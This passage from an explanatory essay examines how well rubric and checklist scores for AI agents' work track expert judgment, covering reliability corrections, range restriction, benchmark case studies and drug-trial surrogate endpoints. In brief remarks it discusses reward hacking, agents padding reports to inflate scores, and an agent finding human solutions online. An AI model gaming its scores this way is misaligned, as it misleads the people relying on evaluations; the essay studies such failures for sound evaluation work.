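It is easy to confuse this with the false positive rate that machine learning papers usually report, which is the share of bad outputs that pass:

P(score ≥ T | expert rejects)

About 72 of the 360 accepted reports (20%) are bad, as are 30 of the 40 rejected ones. The checklist therefore accepts 72 of the 102 bad reports, a false positive rate of 71%. For a manager about to send an accepted report to the board, the relevant figure is the 20% chance that it is bad. The false positive rate matters when deciding whether the checklist is worth running, since it catches fewer than one bad report in three.

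Relative risk compares the two sides of the bar:

relative risk = P(acceptable | score ≥ T) / P(acceptable | score < T)

The relative risk here is 0.80/0.25, or 3.2, so a report that passes is 3.2 times as likely to be acceptable as one that fails. A value of 1 would mean that passing made no difference. Relative risk doesn't show how high the two rates are, so it should always be reported with them. If experts approved 8% of the passing reports and 2.5% of the others, the relative risk would still be 3.2, but 92% of the accepted reports would be bad.

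A calibration curve gives more detail because it shows the share of outputs that experts would accept in each band of scores. Suppose experts would accept 10% of the reports that score below 60, 40% of those from 60 to 79, 75% of those from 80 to 89, and 70% of those from 90 up. The manager can see that 80 is a sensible threshold and that raising it to 90 would gain nothing. The extremal form of Goodhart's law would also appear as a flat or falling stretch at the top of the curve. A single overall correlation would probably miss it because expert acceptance still rises with the score in the lower bands.

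*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined a model judge's scores for 64 emotional support conversations in this way, using ratings from the participants, who were not experts. The overall rank correlation was 0.40, but the judge ranked conversations usefully only in the upper half of the range. The paper advises treating a comparison between two low-scoring models as inconclusive. This pattern is rather uncertain because the 64 conversations were spread over several bands.

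### How noisy ratings lower the correlation

Experts disagree with each other, and graders are not always consistent either. Both kinds of noise pull a correlation towards zero. *A standard for test reliability in group research* sets out the classic formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman derived more than a century ago:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings)

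Reliability here is the share of variation that comes from real differences between outputs rather than noise. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45, the checklist scores have a reliability of 0.9, and the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The implied true correlation is 0.45/√(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67.

This also limits what any criterion can achieve. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates two such limits for its own ratings. The first is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, that is 0.71. The second comes from correlating each rater with the average of the others and shows how well a typical person does.

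Averaging several experts' ratings raises reliability. If one expert's ratings have reliability ρ, the mean of k experts' ratings has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), so averaging three experts raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.75. In the example above, the observed correlation would then be 0.55 instead of 0.45. A company that pays for three experts per report in one year and one expert in the next will see its correlation drop by almost a fifth, even if the checklist and agent stay the same.

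I suspect the right corrected figure for the manager is 0.64 rather than 0.67. It corrects only for the experts' noise (0.45/√0.5), so it measures how well the grader's actual scores track the average judgment of many experts. The 0.67 figure describes a checklist with a noise-free grader, which the manager doesn't have.

The correction can also produce badly wrong estimates. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Their tests were exceptionally noisy, so the correction should usually work better on expert ratings, but the corrected figure should still appear next to the raw one. The formula also assumes that the grader's errors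 and the experts' errors are unrelated. If both overrate polished reports, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

### How a narrower range of scores lowers it

The correlation between checklist scores and expert ratings can fall even when the relationship between them hasn't changed. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 20 points and their correlation is 0.70. A report that scores one point higher on the checklist is then rated 0.7 points higher on average, and the ratings of reports with the same score have a standard deviation of about 14.3. If the agents become more uniform and the standard deviation of the scores halves to 10, both of those figures can stay the same. But differences in score now contribute a standard deviation of only 0.7 × 10 = 7 points to the ratings, whose total standard deviation is √(7² + 14.3²), or about 15.9. The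 correlation therefore drops to 7/15.9, or about 0.44.

In general, if the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Statisticians call this range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who were admitted. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated university admissions and found that the correlation between test scores and later performance depended as much on how the university chose its students as on any real link between the two among applicants.

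A benchmark's agreement with experts can also fall when the AI systems being compared are close in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that their benchmark's scores agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs when they compared only a strong and a weak system, but on 43.4% when they used the same scoring method to compare the two best systems. Some of the drop comes from harder judgments, because the experts also agreed less with each other about the two best systems (55.3%, against 73.1%). Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap between summaries, had near-zero correlation with human judgment among systems as close together as the ones researchers usually compare.

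If the only ratings available come from a restricted range, there is a correction, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, attribute to the psychologist Robert Thorndike. With S for the full standard deviation of the scores and s for the restricted one, it is

ρ = (S/s)r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

Putting 0.44 and a ratio of 2 into the formula gives back 0.70. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter at every score. For accept or reject verdicts, Pfaffel and colleagues were more accurate in simulations when they filled in the missing verdicts many times with plausible values and averaged the results. This method also estimates how many of the rejected cases would have been acceptable. A manager who sampled reports from the whole score range, as recommended in the previous section,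 can weight them instead of using either method.

The correction requires knowing the full spread of scores. *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of an AI-run examination for programming students, compared automated test scores with a separate score for code quality. The correlation was 0.573 on one exercise and 0.017 on another, where most students scored 100. The study applied no correction because its data couldn't support assumptions about the unrestricted distribution. That seems right to me, because scores of 100 don't show how far apart those students would have been on a harder test.

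A narrow range of quality also makes expert ratings less reliable, because the experts' errors stay the same size while the differences they are trying to detect get smaller. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses the formula R = 1 − u²(1 − r), where R is the reliability in the full range, r is the reliability in the restricted range, and u is the restricted spread of the ratings divided by the full spread. In the example above, the spread fell from 20 to 15.9, which would lower a reliability of 0.70 to about 0.53. The manager should therefore measure reliability again in every audit instead of reusing an old figure.

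Comparing correlations from different studies is therefore risky. In the review of model judges in healthcare, 13 studies reported correlations between the judges and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. The low correlations came mostly from studies of counselling and complex clinical text. Models may judge such work badly, but experts may also rate it less consistently, or the outputs may have been more alike.

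### Slope, intercept and residual spread

A falling correlation, then, isn't proof of decoupling. To find out what changed, fit a line to the ratings:

rating = a + b × score + error

The slope b is how much quality goes with an extra point of score. The intercept a moves the whole line up or down, and it is easiest to interpret as the expected rating at the pass mark. The residual spread σ is how much the ratings differ among outputs with the same score. If sₓ is the spread of the scores, the correlation combines three of these quantities:

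r = b·sₓ / √(b²sₓ² + σ²)

The table continues the example, with an average score of 70 and an average rating of 56 at the start.

| What changed between two audits | Correlation | Slope | Expected rating at a score of 80 | Residual spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.70 | 63 | 14 |
| The spread of scores halves | 0.44 | 0.70 | 63 | 14 |
| Expert ratings become much noisier | 0.44 | 0.70 | 63 | 29 |
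| A point of score goes with half as much quality | 0.44 | 0.35 | 59.5 | 14 |
| Padding adds 15 points to every score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 52.5 | 14 |

Three changes can each lower the correlation from 0.70 to 0.44, but only the halved slope is clearly decoupling. A larger residual spread may come from noisier experts, or from agents that now differ in ways the checklist doesn't cover. Comparing two experts' independent ratings of the same outputs can show which, because noisier experts also disagree more with each other.

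The last row worries me most because a manager watching the correlation would see no change. If experts reject reports they rate below 50 and the errors follow a bell curve, then before the padding they would have rejected about 18% of reports scoring exactly 80, and after it about 43%.

The regression should predict ratings from scores, not the reverse. Noise in the ratings makes the slope less certain without biasing it, whereas noise in the scores flattens it. A careless grader therefore weakens the slope, as it should, because the manager has to act on that grader's scores. The two audits should also cover the same range of scores. If last year's reports scored between 40 and 90 and this year's all score above 85, the slope may fall only because the calibration curve was always flat in that range.

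These patterns appear in published comparisons of model judges with people. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and one blind human rater scored 20 pairs of code samples, each made up of raw code and a version cleaned up by a language model. Their rank correlation was 0.77, but the gap the judge found between raw and cleaned code was 2.8 times as large as the gap the human found. Nearly all the disagreement was over the raw code, and the paper's data can't show which of the two was wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small open models as judges. Their correlations with human ratings were 0.275 and 0.340, and their scores averaged 23 and 9.5 points too high.

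A mismatch between judge scores and human scores is less serious if rescaling can fix it, but no pass mark will work well if the judge's scores barely change with quality. Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot grader had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference labels but scored too high by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the pass mark would compensate for most of that error. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests fitting a straight line from judge scores to human scores for each measure. The two were strongly related in its retail tasks, so the judge mainly needed rescaling. The relation was weaker in its telecom tasks, and a linear correction may not close the gap there, according to the paper.

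### BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used several of these statistics to check a single set of rubrics. The benchmark has 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in Excel. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Bankers wrote the rubrics, which average 150 items, each weighted from 1 to 10, and the score is the weighted share of items passed. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash Preview grades the work by opening the files and inspecting the formulas.

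To measure grader error, two bankers marked 1,356 rubric items from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The grader matched the settled verdicts on 88.2% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. The two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6%, and Lau and colleagues conclude that the grader is about as reliable as a trained person. This comparison slightly favors the grader, because settled verdicts contain less noise than a single banker's. The bankers individually matched the settled verdicts on 90.9% and 85.8% of items, though they had helped to produce those verdicts. The grader's false positive rate was 18.6% overall and 39.6% on items about following instructions.

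In a separate test of quality, 21 bankers gave 172 evaluations of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. They rated how close each piece was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as is). Nobody gave a 5. Lau and colleagues counted a 4, meaning light edits, as acceptable. Work that scored at least 0.8 on the rubrics was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work that scored less. For comparison, when one banker had called a piece acceptable, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to do so.

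I would not take much reassurance from how close those two numbers are, for a few reasons. Lau and colleagues chose the 0.8 cutoff because it gave the highest relative risk on these same evaluations. The best of many cutoffs will look better than it is, whereas the bankers' figure of 3.68 had no score cutoff to tune. Choosing the cutoff on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half would have avoided this. The second banker is a low standard for comparison, because agreement was well below 50% where one banker gave one of the better ratings. The bankers also knew the work came from an AI, since one of their questions asked whether they would start from "the AI's output".

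The benchmark reports that bankers were 3.35 times as likely to accept work scoring above 0.8 as work scoring below it, but it doesn't give the two acceptance rates. Those rates matter because the benchmark treats any work above 0.8 as acceptable and reports on that basis that GPT-5.4 passes 16% of tasks. If bankers accept 67% of the work above the cutoff and 20% of the work below it, about 28% of GPT-5.4's work is acceptable. If they accept 6.7% and 2%, the relative risk is still 3.35, but only about 3% of the work is acceptable. A calibration curve from the 172 evaluations would show which estimate is closer.

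Lau and colleagues also had bankers compare work side by side without knowing which model had made each piece. The table shows how often the bankers preferred the work with the higher overall score, excluding ties.

| Models compared | Overall preference | Accuracy | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 75.9% | 82.6% | 51.7% |

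The 97.8% is weaker evidence than it looks because the two models were so far apart. GPT-5.4's average score was about 58 and Grok 4's about 31, and even the older GPT-5.2 outscored Grok 4 on 98% of tasks. Someone who always picked GPT-5.4 without opening a file would probably have done about as well as the rubrics. Comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 is a better test of whether the score can distinguish one piece of work from another, because they were only about five points apart. The 75.9% for that pair is 22 of 29 decisive comparisons, which is above the 50% expected from guessing but has a wide margin of error.

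On formatting, the score did no better than chance for the close pair. Lau and colleagues say this is by design, because senior bankers wanted most of the weight on technical correctness. When questioned afterwards, many bankers admitted they had missed critical checks, such as whether key values in a spreadsheet were typed in or came from formulas. That supports using a rubric for such checks, but it also weakens the 75.9% as evidence for the rubrics, since the bankers may have missed the same things when their preference happened to match the score.

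Finally, Lau and colleagues trained two small models on the rubric scores and found no reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work better, when they inspected the models' runs. The average scores on 20 held-out tasks rose from 0.01 and 0.03 to at most 0.14, so these models were still learning to produce usable files and were far below the 0.8 cutoff. The paper reports no banker ratings from before and after training, so readers can't tell whether quality rose along with the score.

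## Do rubric scores and overall expert judgments agree, and what does disagreement mean?

If a heat pump report passes the checklist but an experienced analyst rejects it, the checklist might omit whatever makes the report useless, or the analyst might have misjudged it. An analyst can also approve a report with a serious fault that a methodical check would have caught, as the bankers in BankerToolBench sometimes did. Schools and medical examiners have compared the two kinds of judgment for decades, so their research is a good place to start.

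### What essay and exam marking found

The main argument for analytic scoring is that markers who apply the same list should give more similar marks. *A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* looked at 325 research projects by medical students. Markers' scores differed by 6.6 points on average under holistic marking and by 3.5 under analytic rubrics, and the share of projects that needed an adjudicator fell from 18.7% to 6.8%.

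This evidence is weaker than it looks because the markers may have been improving anyway. The school marked holistically from 2016 to 2018 and analytically from 2019 to 2021, and the gap was already shrinking before the switch. It fell from 8.0 to 5.6 points during the holistic years and was 5.0 in the first analytic year. By 2021, the year most of the analytic projects date from, it was 3.3.

Other comparisons are mixed. In *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008), two experienced readers' scores correlated at about 0.85 on essays they marked holistically and 0.90 on other tasks that used a blend of both methods. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three formats, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with assessors' overall ratings. But *Objective structured assessment of technical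 competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, found its checklist more reliable than the overall rating. This may be because the checklist graded each item on a five-point scale, while most checklists use yes or no.

Analytic scores can also contain less information than they appear to. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024) describes the halo effect, in which raters fail to separate aspects of a piece of work and give them all similar scores. An analyst who likes the opening summary of the heat pump report may score its sources and forecast generously too. In an extreme case, ten item scores would all reflect the same overall impression.

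Models can appear to score individual items well for the same reason. When *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) asked models for one overall mark on essays by language learners, those marks correlated strongly with human scores for separate aspects of the writing. In some cases they correlated more strongly than the models' scores for that aspect. A high correlation on each item is therefore poor evidence that a grader can tell the items apart.

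It isn't clear that models are worse than people at scoring traits separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated how strongly scores for different traits moved together after allowing for each essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier version of the comparison, which calibrated people and models separately, had given the opposite result, so the result depends a lot on the method.

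The argument for holistic scoring is that no list of manageable length contains everything that matters. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) notes that published rubrics for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection drawn from such rubrics had more than 50. Markers therefore see some essays that seem brilliant without excelling on every criterion, and others that do well on every criterion but are mediocre. Sometimes they can name the missing criterion, but they can't use it because the university has promised students that only the listed ones count. A manager reviewing an agent's report has made no such promise, and can reject it for a flaw the criteria don't cover.

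Sadler also describes markers who trust their overall impression and adjust the item scores until the total matches it. If experts do this, a rubric will seem to agree with their judgment whether or not it has the right criteria. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

Sadler proposes testing whether a list of criteria is sufficient by trying to find or create an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and a poor one that does. The list is good enough only if both attempts fail. For the ten-item heat pump checklist, an analyst could probably write a misleading report with a perfect score in an afternoon. This takes far less work than collecting blind ratings, although it can't show how often an agent would produce such a report.

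Checklists may also penalise skill. An experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with fewer questions than a student and lose a point for each question skipped. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) raised this problem in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, which concerns structured clinical exams where students move through a series of short practical stations. Later research has mostly been more favourable to checklists.

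In many of these exams, the examiner completes a checklist and also gives an overall grade. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, give the results for 230 students at one station:

| | Overall grade: pass | Overall grade: borderline | Overall grade: fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist: pass | 166 | 26 | 0 |
| Checklist: fail | 9 | 22 | 7 |

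Pell and colleagues count a borderline grade as not passing. That gives 26 students who passed only on the checklist (b) and 9 who passed only on the overall grade (c), so the two methods disagree on 15% of students. McNemar's test checks whether such disagreements lean to one side:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 9)² / (26 + 9) = 8.3

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pell and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in this direction often means examiners noticed something the checklist didn't cover, such as unsafe practice.

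However, all 26 of those students were borderline. Among students whom the examiners clearly passed or failed, the checklist and the examiners disagreed nine times, and the checklist was stricter each time. Whether this checklist looks too lenient or too strict therefore depends on how one counts the borderline grades. A manager can avoid the problem by asking experts for a plain accept or reject.

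Across four years of exams, Pell and colleagues found substantial disparity, or lopsided results among borderline students, at 15% to 20% of stations. Some of those stations had looked fine on the standard statistics.

### Scientists judging follow-ups to their own papers

An expert who writes a rubric in advance may later object to something in the work that the rubric doesn't cover. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scientific research. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. An AI agent turned these conditions into detailed rubrics, which the scientists edited. Other agents then did the research and wrote it up. An agent running GPT-6 Astra graded each of the resulting papers, along with its code and logs, against the rubrics.

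For the expert comparison, the author of each original paper received three AI-written follow-ups in random order, without the names of the agents. The author said whether each one met the goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came near the original paper in scientific quality or impact. The researchers split the answers into 247 separate criticisms and calculated two measures:

coverage = criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses / all criticisms

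matching = covered criticisms on which grader and expert agree / covered criticisms

| What the expert was judging | Criticisms | Coverage | Matching | Covered and matched, all criticisms pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it met the set direction | 41 | 100% | 100% | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% | 104 of 133 (78%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% | 35 of 73 (48%) |

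The last column follows from the pooled percentages that Lee and colleagues report, and I think it is the most useful one. The 69% for scientific quality counts only the criticisms that the rubric addressed. The 89% and 69% are also averages that weight each paper equally, however many criticisms it received. Pooling the criticisms lowers coverage from 89% to 75%, because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on papers that received more of them. Overall, the rubric and grader reproduced fewer than half of the experts' criticisms on scientific quality.

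The grader agreed perfectly with the experts on whether follow-ups met the set direction, but this doesn't show that it would recognise a success. It found that none of the benchmark's 135 submissions met all of the scientists' success conditions. If the experts also considered the follow-ups they read to be failures, a grader that failed every follow-up would have agreed with them too.

Both measures also start from faults that the experts found. Neither counts faults that the grader reported but the experts would have dismissed, so a very harsh grader could score well on both.

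The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for matching on scientific quality runs from 54% to 83%. The criticisms come from only a few scientists, who had helped write the rubrics that the study tested. Experts who had never seen the rubrics might have raised more points that the rubrics didn't cover.

One of the missed criticisms was that a paper didn't tell a story or guide its reader through the findings, which no rubric item addressed. In another, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items were about the method's grounding in the literature, so the criticism counted as covered, and the grader gave the paper high marks because it compared the method with several others. This counts against the grader, but the items may have tested for the wrong thing.

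Coverage therefore depends on how closely an item has to match. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *FinAutoRubric*, a system that writes rubrics for financial research. They count an expert's criterion as covered only if the new rubric also states the value the expert expected. For the heat pump report, an item asking for "a market estimate" would not cover an analyst's requirement for a particular figure.

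### Code that passes its tests

Software tests can accurately measure what they cover and still miss most of what a project needs. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

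The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 percentage points either way. METR then reviewed one attempt per task, leaving out those in which the agent had found the human solution online. None of the 15 remaining patches was mergeable, meaning ready to go into the project without substantial extra work. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for:

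| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Most of the faults in the passing patches were ones the developers' tests weren't designed to detect. These faults were about as common in the failing patches, so passing the tests did little to predict whether a patch had them.

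By METR's standard, the tests had a false acceptance rate of 100%, but this is based on only four patches, and the true rate could be as low as 40%. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers hadn't written the original solutions.

METR gave each patch a yes or no on each of the five faults and called it mergeable only if it had none. In effect, the study compared a narrow checklist with this broader one, not with a purely holistic judgment. A maintainer might have accepted a patch with one small gap in its documentation, or rejected one for a reason that wasn't on METR's list.

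METR's estimates of repair time make the tests look more useful than a count of mergeable patches alone, which would make them look worthless. A passing patch needed about 26 minutes of further work. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the tests did predict how much work remained, even though passing them didn't show that a patch was finished.

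Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current agents, so the pass rate and the number of mergeable patches are out of date.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

*Into the Unknown* compares a model's rubric scores with experts' own opinions. If they disagree, the cause could be the model or the rubric. Separating the two requires a crossed design, in which an expert and a model each judge the same outputs twice, once with the rubric and once overall.

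Suppose the manager uses the eleven-item version of the heat pump checklist, which includes the accuracy of the market estimate, and still accepts anything above 80%. These four invented reports show the main patterns:

| Report | Model's rubric score | Expert's rubric score | Expert's overall verdict | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 64% | Reject | Grader error: the model gave credit for things the report doesn't contain |
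| B | 100% | 100% | Reject | Omitted criterion: the recommendation doesn't follow from the figures, and no item asks about that |
| C | 91% | 91% | Reject | Poor aggregation: the only failed item is the market estimate |
| D | 73% | 73% | Accept | Expert oversight: on first reading, the expert missed a wrong estimate, an uncited figure and a wrongly ranked competitor |

Reports B and C look alike from their scores alone. An evaluator can look for reports with identical item results but different overall verdicts. Weights can't explain these differences, because any formula would give those reports the same score. If the differences are more common than ordinary disagreement among experts would produce, the list omits something. If the rejected reports instead tend to fail the same item, that item needs more weight or should become a gate.

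After the expert's overall verdict on report D is locked, the manager can show the expert the failed items and the evidence, then ask whether the verdict would change. If it would, the expert had overlooked something; otherwise, the items are probably too strict or don't matter much. Some experts will defer to any official-looking list, so the manager can include a few wrong findings to see how often experts change their minds anyway. The main analysis should still use the original verdict.

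Experts who have just rejected a report may mark its rubric items harshly, or adjust the marks to fit their verdict, as Sadler describes. Having a different expert apply the rubric avoids this but adds ordinary disagreement between experts. If two analysts disagree on 20% of overall verdicts, then by the calculation used earlier for GDPval, even a perfect checklist would disagree with one analyst on about 11%. Only disagreement above that level needs another explanation.

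*BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that analyse biological images, shows why it is useful to have an expert apply the rubric. Its model grader gave high process scores to runs with poor results. To check whether this was grader error, a cell biologist who hadn't seen the grader's decisions applied the same rubric. The biologist still gave scores between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs with outcome scores below 0.1. The rubric therefore gives high scores to sensible-looking work that produces the wrong answer, and a better grader wouldn't have fixed this.

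A separate weakness, however, was that the grader missed four of the eight critical items the biologist had failed. The two agreed on 97% of the 221 critical items, but the biologist had passed nearly all of them, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.52. The four missed failures matter more than the 97% agreement to a manager deciding whether to trust a gate.

The model's own overall verdict costs the least to collect of the scores in the crossed design, and a conflict with its rubric score can be a useful warning, as it was after training in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Agreement between the two is less informative. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, collected all four kinds of score for student essays and for answers to written instructions. On three sets of essays, Kendall's tau between people's overall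 and analytic scores was between 0.59 and 0.68. For GPT-4o, scoring each criterion in a separate prompt, it was between 0.76 and 0.84. Part of the difference arises because different people gave the two kinds of human score, whereas one model gave both of its own and can easily miss the same problems in both.

### How wording and format change agreement

If the crossed design points to grader error, rewording the items may be enough. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gave a model grader the rubric people had used to score coding agents' work, but the grader's scores didn't match the human scores closely enough. The researchers then reworded the scoring instructions over several rounds, keeping the dimensions, weights and human scores fixed. The grader reached human-level agreement on several of the 11 dimensions. This kind of tuning can't fix a rubric that is missing a criterion, because it only fits the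 grader to people's scores on the same rubric.

The number of items in each prompt can matter more than their wording. For the written instructions, Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each response. Its tau with expert scores was 0.46 when it answered each question in a separate prompt, but only 0.17 when it answered them all at once, because it was heavily biased towards yes. Llama 3.1, an open model, had almost the same drop. The effect on essays was smaller and less consistent.

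Adding examples and context usually helped GPT-4o grade essays. On word choice in one essay set, these additions raised its tau with human scores from 0.45 with separate prompts alone to 0.55, but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to these additions, but a manager who changes the grader model should still retest the rubric.

More detailed scoring doesn't always bring a model's scores closer to experts' scores. On the written instructions, GPT-4o agreed with experts better on overall scores (0.54) than on item scores (0.46). *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded work. A single rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, while breaking the criteria into smaller parts consistently did worse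 than simpler methods.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage of separate prompts, because Huynh and colleagues measured that advantage on the item scores, while Dev and colleagues looked at the final score. A grader can become more accurate on each item and still produce a worse total if the rule for combining the item scores is poor, so both the item scores and the total need checking.

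A strict combining rule can also make the result unstable. Lee and colleagues ran two graders four times each on 52 of the research papers in *Into the Unknown*, where a paper had to pass every item in a category. On items about the research direction, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating in all four runs 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 90% of the time. But Opus gave the same overall grade in all four runs to only 58% of papers, while Astra did so for 87%, because a larger share of Opus's inconsistent ratings were on items that decided the overall grade. If the heat pump checklist has gates, the manager should have the model grade those items several times and use the majority verdict.

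Explicit items may help most where partial credit is hard to judge. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten answers to a physics problem. They scored the first ten on six broad skills and the other ten on a checklist of specific steps. The checklist produced more consistent scores, but since each rubric was used on different answers, differences between the answers may explain some of the gain. Agreement was weakest on middling work, which is worrying if the pass mark falls there.

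A shared rubric can also raise agreement without improving the judgment. In *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising essays, two experts' total scores agreed more closely with a model that used the rubric than with one that didn't (weighted kappa of 0.88 against 0.76). But the experts scored by the same criteria, so a fairer test would compare both models with experts who judged the essays before seeing any rubric.

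## What do drug trials and school tests show about relying on a substitute measure?

An acceptance criterion can agree closely with expert judgment until someone tries to raise the score. Doctors and education officials have relied on substitute measures under this pressure for decades, and researchers in both fields have checked what happened to the outcomes those measures stood in for.

Medical researchers call a substitute measure a surrogate endpoint. It is a laboratory result or physical sign, such as cholesterol or tumour size, that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers use surrogates mainly because they give results sooner. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe a group of breast cancer trials in which it took about 13 years for a fifth of the patients to die, but about six for a fifth to relapse or die.

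### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. These arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*). Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether suppressing the arrhythmias reduced deaths.

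The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if the drug had already suppressed their arrhythmia, so the treatment worked as judged by the surrogate. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Sudden deaths, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed a higher risk of death with moricizine too.

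The original correlation was real, since patients with these arrhythmias did die more often. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. One proposed explanation, mentioned by Lane and Tinker (2017) in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, is that the drugs slowed electrical conduction and so made some dangerous rhythms easier to sustain. CAST doesn't show that the drugs harm everyone, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

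The same surrogate can fail for one treatment and work for another. Fleming and DeMets describe a combined analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which cut cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. A Scandinavian trial of simvastatin then found a 25% drop in cholesterol and a 30% drop in total deaths. So whether cholesterol is a good surrogate depends on the treatment used to lower it. Similarly, giving an agent a fact-checking tool and training it on the checklist might each raise its heat pump reports' scores by ten points, even though only the tool makes the reports better.

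### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a trial could safely use a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets summarise them as two requirements: the surrogate must correlate with the true outcome, and it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on that outcome. With T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, these are

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

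P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

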